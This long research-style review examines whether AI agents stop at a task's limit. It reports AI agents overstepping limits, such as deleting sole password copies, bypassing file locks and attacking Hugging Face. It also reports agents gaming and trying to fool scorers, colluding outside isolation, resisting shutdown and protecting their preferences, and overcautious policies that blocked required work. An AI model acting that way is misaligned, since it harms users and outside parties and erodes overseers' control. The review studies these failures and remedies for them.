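Models that nearly always stopped when working alone overreached in a fifth of tasks when they worked under three levels of supervisors. The number of agents doesn't explain the difference, since networks of eight equals had as many workers as the largest hierarchy but overreached less often. When a task's limit was lost, more than seven times in ten it was lost at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the task. Deeper hierarchies mainly gave agents more opportunities to act on an instruction that had already lost its limit.

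GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model involved in the Codex incident, weakened or dropped the limit in 44.7 per cent of tasks across the team arrangements. Whether a reserved action followed depended on which model did the work. When Sol both led a hierarchy and did the work, it took a reserved action in only 1 per cent of tasks. When the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano worked under a Sol lead, the figure was 24.9 per cent. In these tasks, the more capable model usually stopped at the preparation even when nobody had passed on the instruction to stop there. This is some evidence against the view that restraint declines as capability grows, but it compares only two models, and OpenAI had itself warned that Sol sometimes takes destructive actions nobody asked for.

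Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was a separate checker that compared each pending action with the user's original request. It reduced overreach in every set of models and lowered the share of completed tasks by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other was a written policy that agents passed down the chain and could narrow but not widen. This prevented overreach, but the agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the actions the task required. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call for clear roles and boundaries whenever one agent delegates to another. Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests that those boundaries are safer in a record outside the chain than in the agents' restatements.

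Refusals of harmful requests also often fail to carry over when a model delegates. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that most models tested carried out more harmful tasks when one copy delegated to another, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out fewer.

Armstrong described a somewhat different failure. His satisficer predicts that its helper will never stop, and its goal gives it no reason to prevent that, whereas the lead agents in *MasDrift* mostly seem to have left something out when they delegated. The checker's success is consistent with this explanation, because an agent's poor summary can't corrupt the original request. The results show that a team can overreach even if each member stops reliably on its own.

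*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) addresses successors more directly. Hao and Ho trained five models on short statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, goal or preferences. The statements included no wishes or plans. The original models judged an identical copy to be themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of responses, compared with 83 per cent for the versions trained to identify with their preferences. When given control over a successor, models trained to identify with something that can be copied, such as weights or preferences, tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

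An agent that builds successors like itself might pass on its restraint. But the versions that had learned to identify with their preferences also rejected a proposal to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than the original models. Reflective stability can therefore conflict with corrigibility, because an agent that protects its habit of stopping may also protect its mistakes, including a mistaken idea of when to stop.

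### A chain of successors

A direct test would start with agents at several levels of capability that all stop reliably when they work alone. Each would get a long job and a choice of two helpers that cost the same and are equally likely to succeed. One helper stops after handing in its work, and the other continues until somebody switches it off. The user would state the limit once, at the beginning. After the job, each agent would choose the training examples for its successor, which would face the same choice of helpers. This would repeat for ten generations with nobody correcting the agents.

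If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, later generations will choose the tireless helper more often, and this shift will be fastest among the most capable agents. If the share choosing the helper that stops holds steady or rises at every level of capability, agents can pass on boundedness without outside safeguards. In half of the chains, agents should be shown the user's original request again before every choice. If only those chains keep the limit, agents in the others were forgetting it, and a checker like the one in *MasDrift* would help. If agents that are shown the request still choose the tireless helper, Armstrong's argument describes them correctly.

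## What current AI systems do with bounded tasks

Nobody has yet run a chain of successors like that, but researchers have watched thousands of AI agents do small, harmless jobs. These agents had no special training to stop when the job was done. Some did more than the user asked, and others stopped before finishing.

### Doing more than the job

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four programming agent products to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live database. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four deleted the passwords.

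An agent product is the software that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Qu and colleagues wrote 500 harmless tasks and ran the same three models in each of the four products. They counted a run as overreach if the agent changed something the request didn't authorize, or read a file they had marked as sensitive. These are the shares of runs with overreach, and in the last column the share of tasks completed:

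| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

How often a system overreached depended more on the product than on the model. Sonnet overreached in more than a quarter of its runs in Claude Code but in about one in a hundred in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so the overreach elsewhere doesn't seem to have been necessary to get the work done. The true rates are probably somewhat lower. In a sample of 50 runs, the automatic checker caught every case of overreach that a person found, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all from one type of task.

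How clearly the user states the limits also matters. Qu and colleagues ran 76 tasks in Claude Code with and without a paragraph setting out what the user permitted. Removing the paragraph raised Sonnet's rate of overstepping from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent and GLM's from zero to 17.1 per cent. For GLM, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger set of tasks, where the wording, files and other features also varied. The direction of the effect is consistent with *MasDrift*, where agents working alone hardly ever took a step that the user had expressly reserved.

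An agent can complete its task and overreach in the same run. *SNARE* (2026), which scores task completion and overreach separately, describes Sonnet 4.6 writing a database script in Claude Code. The model read the files it needed, then opened a settings file outside the task and copied the live database's address into the script. A benchmark that checked only the finished script would have counted this run as a success.

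Models may recognize invented situations like these as tests. To make that less likely, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real programming sessions. They cut each session off partway, then had a second AI model play the user and supply the computer's responses while the model under test played the agent. In just five of 900 continuations, the model under test wrote that the situation might be artificial.

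One scenario came close to testing directly whether agents stop. The user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, so an agent had finished once it answered. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, changed files anyway in 31 sessions out of 100, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A person who checked ten of these sessions found that three involved only trivial edits to comments or notes, which the automatic judge had counted. Other changes were more substantial, as when a user asked Kimi why it had made a program carry on silently after an error, and Kimi agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files.

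In another scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. Each of the three models got around the lock in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. A lock can look like a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the scenario with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek then left the lock alone every time. Kimi still got around it in 13 sessions, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule but concluded that it needed to work around it.

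Getting around a lock is persistence before the task is finished, while changing files after answering a question is extra work. Persistence was much more common in these sessions. Yudkowsky's argument from training on hard problems also predicts persistence most directly, since it predicts extra work after the task is finished only with a further assumption.

Lim and Neo quote reports in which AI companies describe similar behaviour in their new models. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Anthropic reported "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 was excessively proactive, and suspected that its training on long tasks was the cause. These reports show that overreach happens outside experiments, but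 "rare" is too vague to compare between companies or over time.

Lim and Neo had a judge score sessions for overreach on a scale from 1 to 10. About seven in ten sessions got a 1, the lowest score.

### Stopping too soon

Other agents fail in the opposite way, by stopping too early. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests agents on making a language model run faster. Settling early was one of the main patterns of failure, even though the task has no natural end and a maximizer would use all the time available. One agent had a working system, a valid measurement and plenty of time left, but stopped experimenting after one attempt ran out of memory. Some agents also cheated on the measurement, so giving up easily and cheating can both occur on the same kind of task.

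On *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study, agents stopped prematurely about twice as often in the lowest-scoring group of attempts as in attempts overall. They also got stuck in a loop of retries about twice as often in that group. Of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group, only one ended prematurely and none got stuck in a loop. Doing well on these tasks required agents both to keep working and to notice when repeating the same approach was useless.

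*HarnessBank* (2026) describes two problems in models from the Qwen family. Sometimes the model kept reasoning until it had used up its allowance, and returned nothing. Other times it submitted an answer it hadn't checked. The first problem was the main one in four of six areas of work. The fix was to switch off the model's extended reasoning, but only after it had run on too long. A remedy developed on a 27-billion-parameter model also raised a 397-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics by 11 points, so the larger model evidently had the same problem.

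Some AI systems fail to stop because they manage time badly, which isn't evidence that they are maximizers. A maximizer seeking more certainty wouldn't reason for so long that it never gave an answer. Quitting early also isn't evidence that a system aims only for a good enough result, because most of the agents that quit early did so before they had one.

### Keeping a number at its target

A goal with a target level is a cleaner test, because too much is as bad as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a number near its target. The number drifted at random, and at each step the model chose how much to add. The model also saw a score, which fell if the number was too high or too low. Each model went through ten trials of 100 steps.

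Both models mostly managed this with one number. With two independent numbers, they often let one keep growing past its target, usually after a good start. In one trial, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then began adding three or four to the second number at nearly every step and finished 227 above the target. In another, its additions grew from 10 to 15, 20 and 25, and eventually to 325, and the number finished 10,978 above its target.

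A related test had the models divide ten units per step between two goods, with each additional unit of a good worth less than the last. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but by step 11 it was giving everything to the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

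Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models appear bounded but have an underlying bias towards maximizing one thing without limit. The runaway trials don't fit that description very well. A maximizer with no cap on its additions would ask for an enormous amount at once, but GPT-4o mini counted up in fives, as though it were continuing a sequence of numbers. It also went on while its visible score was getting worse, so it wasn't maximizing the score either. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, which they grant could explain part of the unbounded behaviour. For these trials, that seems a better explanation than a bias towards maximizing.

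Anyone relying on the number faces the same excess whether the system is stuck in a repeated pattern or aiming for a high number, but the remedies differ. Clearing the record of recent steps might help the first system recover, whereas the second would start raising the number again.

### Two security tests

In September 2024 OpenAI reported the best-known early case of an agent exceeding its task, which prompted Yudkowsky's remarks about o1. In a test, an early version of that model, o1-preview, had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The target failed to start because of a bug. The model found that the testers had accidentally left a way into the system that managed the targets, and used it to start a copy of the target that revealed the flag. OpenAI noted that this resembled instrumental convergence, because the model had gathered more resources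 when its goal turned out to be impossible.

Once the model had the flag, it had what the task required. The case shows that the model persisted when it met an obstacle, but gives little evidence of what it would have done with extra time.

In a much larger case in July 2026, agents did keep working after they had found the answer. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must find a flag by exploiting one specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI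 models and data.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things as they put in more effort.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Wijk, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and his colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that this was also the most common reason the agents gave in their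 reasoning for joining the attack, and that they wanted the knowledge to trick the scorer.

OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about. Many agents had held the correct flag for days, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

In the cauldron example's terms, the cauldron was full and the broom kept working because it doubted whether anyone would count it as full. But this doubt was much larger than the tiny ones that keep a maximizer working, and the agents had good reason for it, since their instructions said they would fail if they used any other route. An honest agent with an impossible task could not finish successfully, and OpenAI now lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

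The incident is therefore better evidence about whether AI systems give up on impossible tasks than about whether they stop after finishing a task. The impossible tasks weren't bounded in Arbital's sense, because no amount of permitted effort could complete them.

The same thing happened with office work. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files on the internet that the agent couldn't reach. The agent reasoned for a long time and then tried, without success, to break through a company server to get online, when it could have reported that the files were missing.

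An atypical internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the July activity. The news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of it as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". But the other agents used Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

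### Misjudged limits, scores and imitation

Much of the overreach on ordinary tasks seems to come from agents misjudging what the user would allow. Agents overreached less when the request spelled out the limits, and Terra and DeepSeek left the locked file alone once they had a rule to follow. A system that cared only about finishing the edit would have had just as much reason to unlock the file with the rule as without it. This explanation doesn't fit Kimi's 13 sessions, at least those where it cited the rule and then looked for a way around it.

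Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the July attack was out of scope and unethical, so confusion doesn't explain it. One agent reasoned that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorized and risky, then weighed this against the chance that it might lead to a solution.

The agents spent days looking for ways to fake the record of having exploited the specified weakness. This suggests that they were pursuing the score rather than the task, since an agent that wanted to exploit the weakness would have gained nothing by faking the record. OpenAI also found that one training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code, and that these attempts became more frequent as the run went on.

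Whether an agent is pursuing a score affects when it stops, because an agent can be sure it has secured a score. If the agents had known what OpenAI's scorer checked, many could have submitted the flag on the first day, and they would have had no obvious reason to attack anyone. A score-seeking agent might therefore stop promptly when it knows how its work will be graded and keep going when it doesn't. Outside training there is usually no scorer, so it is hard to predict what such an agent will treat as the end of a job.

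Imitation probably helped the attack spread. During its busiest period, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in quickly. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns behind the incident. In one exchange, an agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorized, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. But imitation can't have started the attack, since the first agents had nobody to copy. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and took no part.

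The idea that models pursue a goal relentlessly must also be consistent with the random element in their errors, which Hägele and colleagues found to grow with the length of the work. Even among attempts at the same programming task, those with more actions than usual had a larger random share of error than those with fewer, although average scores were similar.

They also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their consistent error shrank faster with size than their random error. This suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. In actual language models, errors became more goal-like with size on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

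Those results seem to conflict with the July case, in which hundreds of agents worked for days on one scheme, but the conditions differed. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers and rewards they believed had no serious flaws. They warned that if the training objective is badly specified, the resulting consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The July agents had learned from flawed rewards, and they could also correct and build on one another's work. Averaging several answers reduced random error in Hägele and colleagues' experiments, and a large group sharing its results may do something similar, although the July agents also got in one another's way quite often.

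### An old forecast about shutdown

Arbital once predicted that AI systems would, by default, start trying to avoid being switched off once they understood that they were AIs running on computers, that the programmers around them could be modelled as agents, and that the wider world affected their goals. It expected such a system to reason that it didn't want to be shut down and to consider how to prevent this. Developers would need to have solved the shutdown problem by then.

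In 2025 a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to meet every condition of the forecast, and asked whether anyone wanted to predict that it would hack into Anthropic to prevent its own retirement. Another reader replied that a sensible AI wouldn't try, because it would fail, and that winning a loyal following among users would be a better plan. That is a fair point about hacking, but it makes the forecast much harder to check, since an AI that does nothing might be waiting for a better opportunity.

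Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, reported that the resistance fell to zero when his team told the models that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing. It stayed at zero when the team said that a better model would replace them. A member of Palisade answered that in its own tests some models still resisted despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown, and that making the problems harder had almost no effect. The models' behaviour depends a great deal on the wording of the instructions, which one wouldn't expect if they had a strong general wish to keep running.

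The July agents met Arbital's conditions more fully than Sonnet 4.5 did, and for a time they had administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Yet the motives that Wijk and colleagues describe concern the scorer. Some agents even gave up their own runs to help the group learn what the scorer did. Others on the board recruited them to try risky experiments or submit early, and some crashed or ended their runs as a result.

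Arbital's forecast has not come true as a statement about what happens by default at that level of understanding, but the reasoning behind it has held up better. Arbital reasoned that an agent would protect itself because it had to keep running to achieve its goal, and these agents protected whatever seemed necessary to achieve the goal. An agent that doesn't mind being switched off may therefore still arrange for its work to continue. The agent that started the board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, and agents set up devices that would send information back after their own runs had ended.

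### Whether better models overreach more

Comparisons between models at one point in time show no clear trend with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally the strongest of the three models in Qu and colleagues' table, had the highest rate of overreach in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. Qu and colleagues conclude that the policy built into each product explains the differences better than capability does. In Lim and Neo's audits, each of the three models had the highest rate in one of the three scenarios. In *MasDrift*, the more capable of two OpenAI models did better.

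The main evidence that overreach increases over time comes from OpenAI's training run, which followed one model as training continued. But the run rewarded some of the cheating, so it shows what happens when training reinforces overreach. A model could have become just as capable without being rewarded for cheating. The July incident is also inconclusive. Its main model was about the same size as Sol and had extra training in persistence, and each model's share of the activity depends partly on how many agents OpenAI launched with it.

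The possible damage from overreach has grown. In 2024 o1-preview restarted a broken test, and two years later hundreds of agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. But the tasks, the time allowed and the number of agents also changed, so comparing the two incidents doesn't show whether a given model is more inclined to overreach on a given task.

Even a trial that held the tasks fixed could mislead, because an agent that quits early has less chance to go too far. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and overreach happens only in tasks they finish. The numbers are invented:

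| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 400 | 900 |
| Tasks with overreach | 40 | 54 |
| Overreach as a share of all tasks | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Overreach as a share of finished tasks | 10% | 6% |

The newer model overreaches on more tasks overall, but it does so less often when it gets far enough to have the chance. The third row is therefore more relevant to deciding whether to deploy it on a thousand jobs, and the fourth to testing Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. *SNARE* scores both success and overreach in each run, as such a comparison requires, but it would have to cover several generations of the same model family in an unchanged agent product.

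The target-level tests used two small models from 2024, so they don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would hold both numbers steady.

There may also be no single trend in overreach as models improve. A better model is more likely to find a permitted solution when one exists, so it has less reason to use someone else's password or bypass a lock. If there is no permitted solution, the model can only report failure or take a forbidden route, and a better model will know more such routes. Overreach could therefore fall on the tasks people normally give agents while rising on tasks with no permitted solution. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this, but nobody has measured both effects in the same models.

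## What happens when AI systems are trained to stop

If an agent was never trained to stop, its overreach is weak evidence about what such training could achieve. Nobody has yet trained exactly the behaviour in dispute, but researchers have trained several similar behaviours. The questions for each attempt are what they trained, whether the training worked, how much it reduced the system's usefulness, and whether the result carried over to new or harder tasks.

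### Shorter reasoning

The most common training of this kind teaches a model when to stop reasoning. A language model ends an answer by producing an end marker, so its own output determines how long it reasons. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to make it finish sooner. ThinkPrune gives no reward for any answer longer than a cutoff, then lowers the cutoff in stages. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows as an answer runs further past a length limit. The scheme in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) rewards short correct answers more than long ones, but keeps the reward for every correct answer at or above a set minimum.

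Models do learn to reason more briefly when training penalises long reasoning, and how much performance they lose depends on how harsh the penalty is. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy often rises with length up to a peak and then levels off or falls, so a model that reasons past the peak could stop there without losing accuracy. *DARTS* (2026) found that a harsher penalty lowered performance on later tasks by 2 to 7 per cent.

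In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AI companies wouldn't train systems against doing too much. But companies do have a motive to limit how much a model reasons, by Drexler's argument about waste, since every extra word takes computing time. Training a model to reason less doesn't penalize extra actions, so a model that thinks briefly about a sum might still rearrange a user's files after finishing a program.

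### Optimizing one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Google DeepMind, for training agents so that they don't learn long schemes their overseers can't follow. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if the whole run that follows it earns a high total reward. The total looks like this, where r₁ is the immediate reward and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less:

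r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA drops every reward after r₁ and adds an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. This is a way to train something like Christiano's approval-directed agent.

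In one of the three test environments, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 points per step. If it first uses a box to block the camera, the run continues and it can push both boxes in. An agent that takes 10 steps to push in one box as intended earns 0.90 points, while one that takes 30 steps to block the camera and push in both earns 1.70.

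Agents that optimized over a long enough stretch learned to block the camera that signaled when the job was finished. The MONA agent pushed one box in. Blocking the camera earned it no immediate reward and no credit in the approval score, which came from a policy that did the job as intended.

The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. In the other, it rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training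 the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and described the same figures more doubtfully when the applicant was English. MONA prevented both behaviours, although it used the same rewards and nobody had to detect the cheating.

Measured reward was lower under MONA, but on the programming task the MONA model's code did better on separate, more thorough tests. The loss in performance would be larger where an agent could find excellent moves that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have found it. For that reason they advise against using the method on today's systems, whose mistakes do limited harm.

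These experiments don't show whether the restraint carries over to unfamiliar work. MONA removes one reason for a model to learn long schemes, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learned to pursue them elsewhere might still do so. The protection also depends on how overseers determine their approval. When the approval for a loan summary came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the trained model learned to influence the copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

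As in Christiano's design, the overseer decides when a MONA agent stops. But training gives the MONA agent no incentive to tamper with the camera so that it can keep working.

### No preference about running time

Elliott Thornley, who argued that rational agents can have gaps in their preferences, wants to use such gaps to make agents accept shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory here is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The condition has two parts:

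- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.
- It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

An agent that collects coins would rather have four coins than two if both runs last ten minutes. It has no preference between two coins in ten minutes and four coins in twenty, which in practice means it chooses between them at random.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way on small grids. Each grid had coins of different values and a button that delayed shutdown. The agent went through the same grid many times, without any memory of its earlier choices. For collecting a coin it received this reward:

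λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

The second part, c/m, is the coin's value divided by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Doing as well as possible in a short run therefore pays as much as doing so in a long one. In the first part, λ is 0.9, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of lengths available, and a counts how often the agent has already chosen this length. With two lengths to choose from, the first part works out as follows:

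| Earlier attempts | Multiplier for another long run | Multiplier for a short run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One long run | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Three long runs | 0.85 | 1.17 |

The agent earns less reward when it repeats the same run length, but it can't remember which length it chose last time, so it can't alternate deliberately. Its best policy is to choose between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, and then collect as much as it can in a run of that length.

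Cullen and colleagues scored "neutrality" by how evenly the agent spread its choices across lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores 0.47. They scored "usefulness" as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available at the length it had chosen. On 200 grids unlike those in training, two kinds of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents with ordinary training, perhaps because choosing at random had kept them from memorizing the training grids. A language model that faced similar choices in words scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness. So the training worked without reducing usefulness as Cullen and colleagues define it.

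*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that that definition measures performance relative to the length of the run. An agent that collects two coins out of two in a short run gets the maximum score, even if it could have collected four by running longer. Cullen and colleagues chose the definition because an agent that always pursues the larger total has a reason to resist shutdown.

A neutral agent also presses the delay button half the time when pressing it is free. What Thornley needs is an agent that won't give anything up to influence when it shuts down. In a later version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues tested this in a setting unlike the training, where two small language models could pay to change the time of shutdown:

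| | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, trained for neutrality | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, trained for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is some of the best evidence that a trained lack of ambition can carry over to a new kind of choice, but it carried over only partly. A 30 per cent chance of interfering with shutdown would be alarming in a powerful agent that makes that choice many times a day.

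This training concerns shutdown more than finishing a task. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to act roughly like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. Such an agent wouldn't resist being shut down, but until then it would pursue its goal as hard as any other maximizer, and it might build helpers. In the forum version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues argue that hiding the helpers wouldn't be worthwhile for the agent, so people would probably notice and step in. This is a useful safeguard against an agent that keeps going, but it doesn't make the agent stop when its task is done.

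### Valuing more resources less and less

Some researchers have tried to train an agent for which extra resources soon become nearly worthless, the opposite of the limitless drive that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Such an agent would also be averse to risk, preferring a modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing a fortune.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the value of x dollars as u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). Going from nothing to $100 raises this value by 0.63, while going from $1,000 to $1,100 raises it by only 0.00003. An agent with these values prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, but it still takes some gambles, such as a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

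They described this attitude in a short first-person "constitution", with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put the constitution in one copy of a model's instructions, then trained a second copy, without the constitution, to answer open-ended questions about uncertain decisions more like the first copy did. None of the training questions used the format of the test, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities.

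The method worked well on two Gemma models from Google and less well on two Qwen models from Alibaba. Dhoot and colleagues also changed the test, for example by placing the decision inside a longer task or replacing the probabilities with words like "likely", and the results were almost the reverse. The best Qwen versions made the risk-averse choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, while models trained directly on the menus did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. With Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The Gemma models' risk aversion also carried over from money to computing time and, more weakly, to decisions about saving lives.

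Training hardly affected the models' general knowledge, with scores on a standard test staying within 1.5 percentage points of the originals. But all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, an unintended effect, and the largest Gemma model rejected every favourable gamble in a set designed to detect excessive caution.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to be risk-averse in low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. The risk aversion partly carried over. However, the questions involved imaginary bank balances, and a model that answers them sensibly might still act differently when it has access to real computers.

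Diminishing value brings an agent closer to stopping, but the value never quite reaches its ceiling, so the agent still needs some penalty for effort to make it quit. Risk aversion can make overwork worse. Suppose an agent will lose $500 if the cauldron turns out not to be full, and one more check would cut the chance of that from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The check is worth $4.50 to an agent that maximizes expected dollars, but an agent with the values above would pay about $77 for it. Training agents to avoid large losses makes them less willing to gamble on rebellion, but it also makes them more willing to keep checking the cauldron.

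### Giving an AI what it wants

Redwood Research would leave the AI's wants unchanged and satisfy the ones that are easy to satisfy. If a model wants high scores, for example, developers can give it a perfect score after each task, in a copy they never deploy. To set the size of the reward, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever easily granted thing it wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then give it that reward for every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

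An AI whose wants could all be satisfied with few resources would then have little to gain from rebelling. It would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times the probability that the developers would keep their promise. If it put that probability at 90 per cent, it would need to be more than 89 per cent sure of winning.

Redwood doesn't expect this to control vastly more powerful systems, and even a weaker AI may try less hard once it is satisfied. The desire for reward may be what keeps a model working after its code has failed the tests ten times, and without that desire the model may give up before the task is finished. Developers could train the AI to try harder again, but it might then stop being satisfied with small rewards, just as people get used to a higher income. Redwood acknowledges that there "might be a fundamental trade-off between safety and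 trying hard", which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

Redwood has run only a very small trial. It offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing the model most wanted. Claude generally denied having such wants. In one attempt it reluctantly chose the donation, and in another it declined both options. So there is no evidence yet about whether satisfied models stop sooner, or how much work they leave undone.

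### Written rules for staying within a task

AI companies have tried this on a much larger scale. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, dated January 2026, under which Claude should put safety first when its aims conflict, chiefly by not undermining human oversight. On long jobs, Claude should take special care before doing anything destructive. If it notices activity continuing around a question that is already settled, it may bring the work to a close or alert a person. If it can't do a task without bypassing a safeguard, it should report that. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, an agent should keep to a scope agreed with the user, covering which subgoals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop or ask. Models also shouldn't adopt goals of their own, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown.

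Together these passages come close to describing finished-task behaviour. Dhoot and colleagues' results give some reason to think that such documents can work, and some indication of how to write them. All four models became more risk-averse from statements about what kind of agent they are than from rules of the form "whenever this happens, do that". Extra worked examples usually made the results worse.

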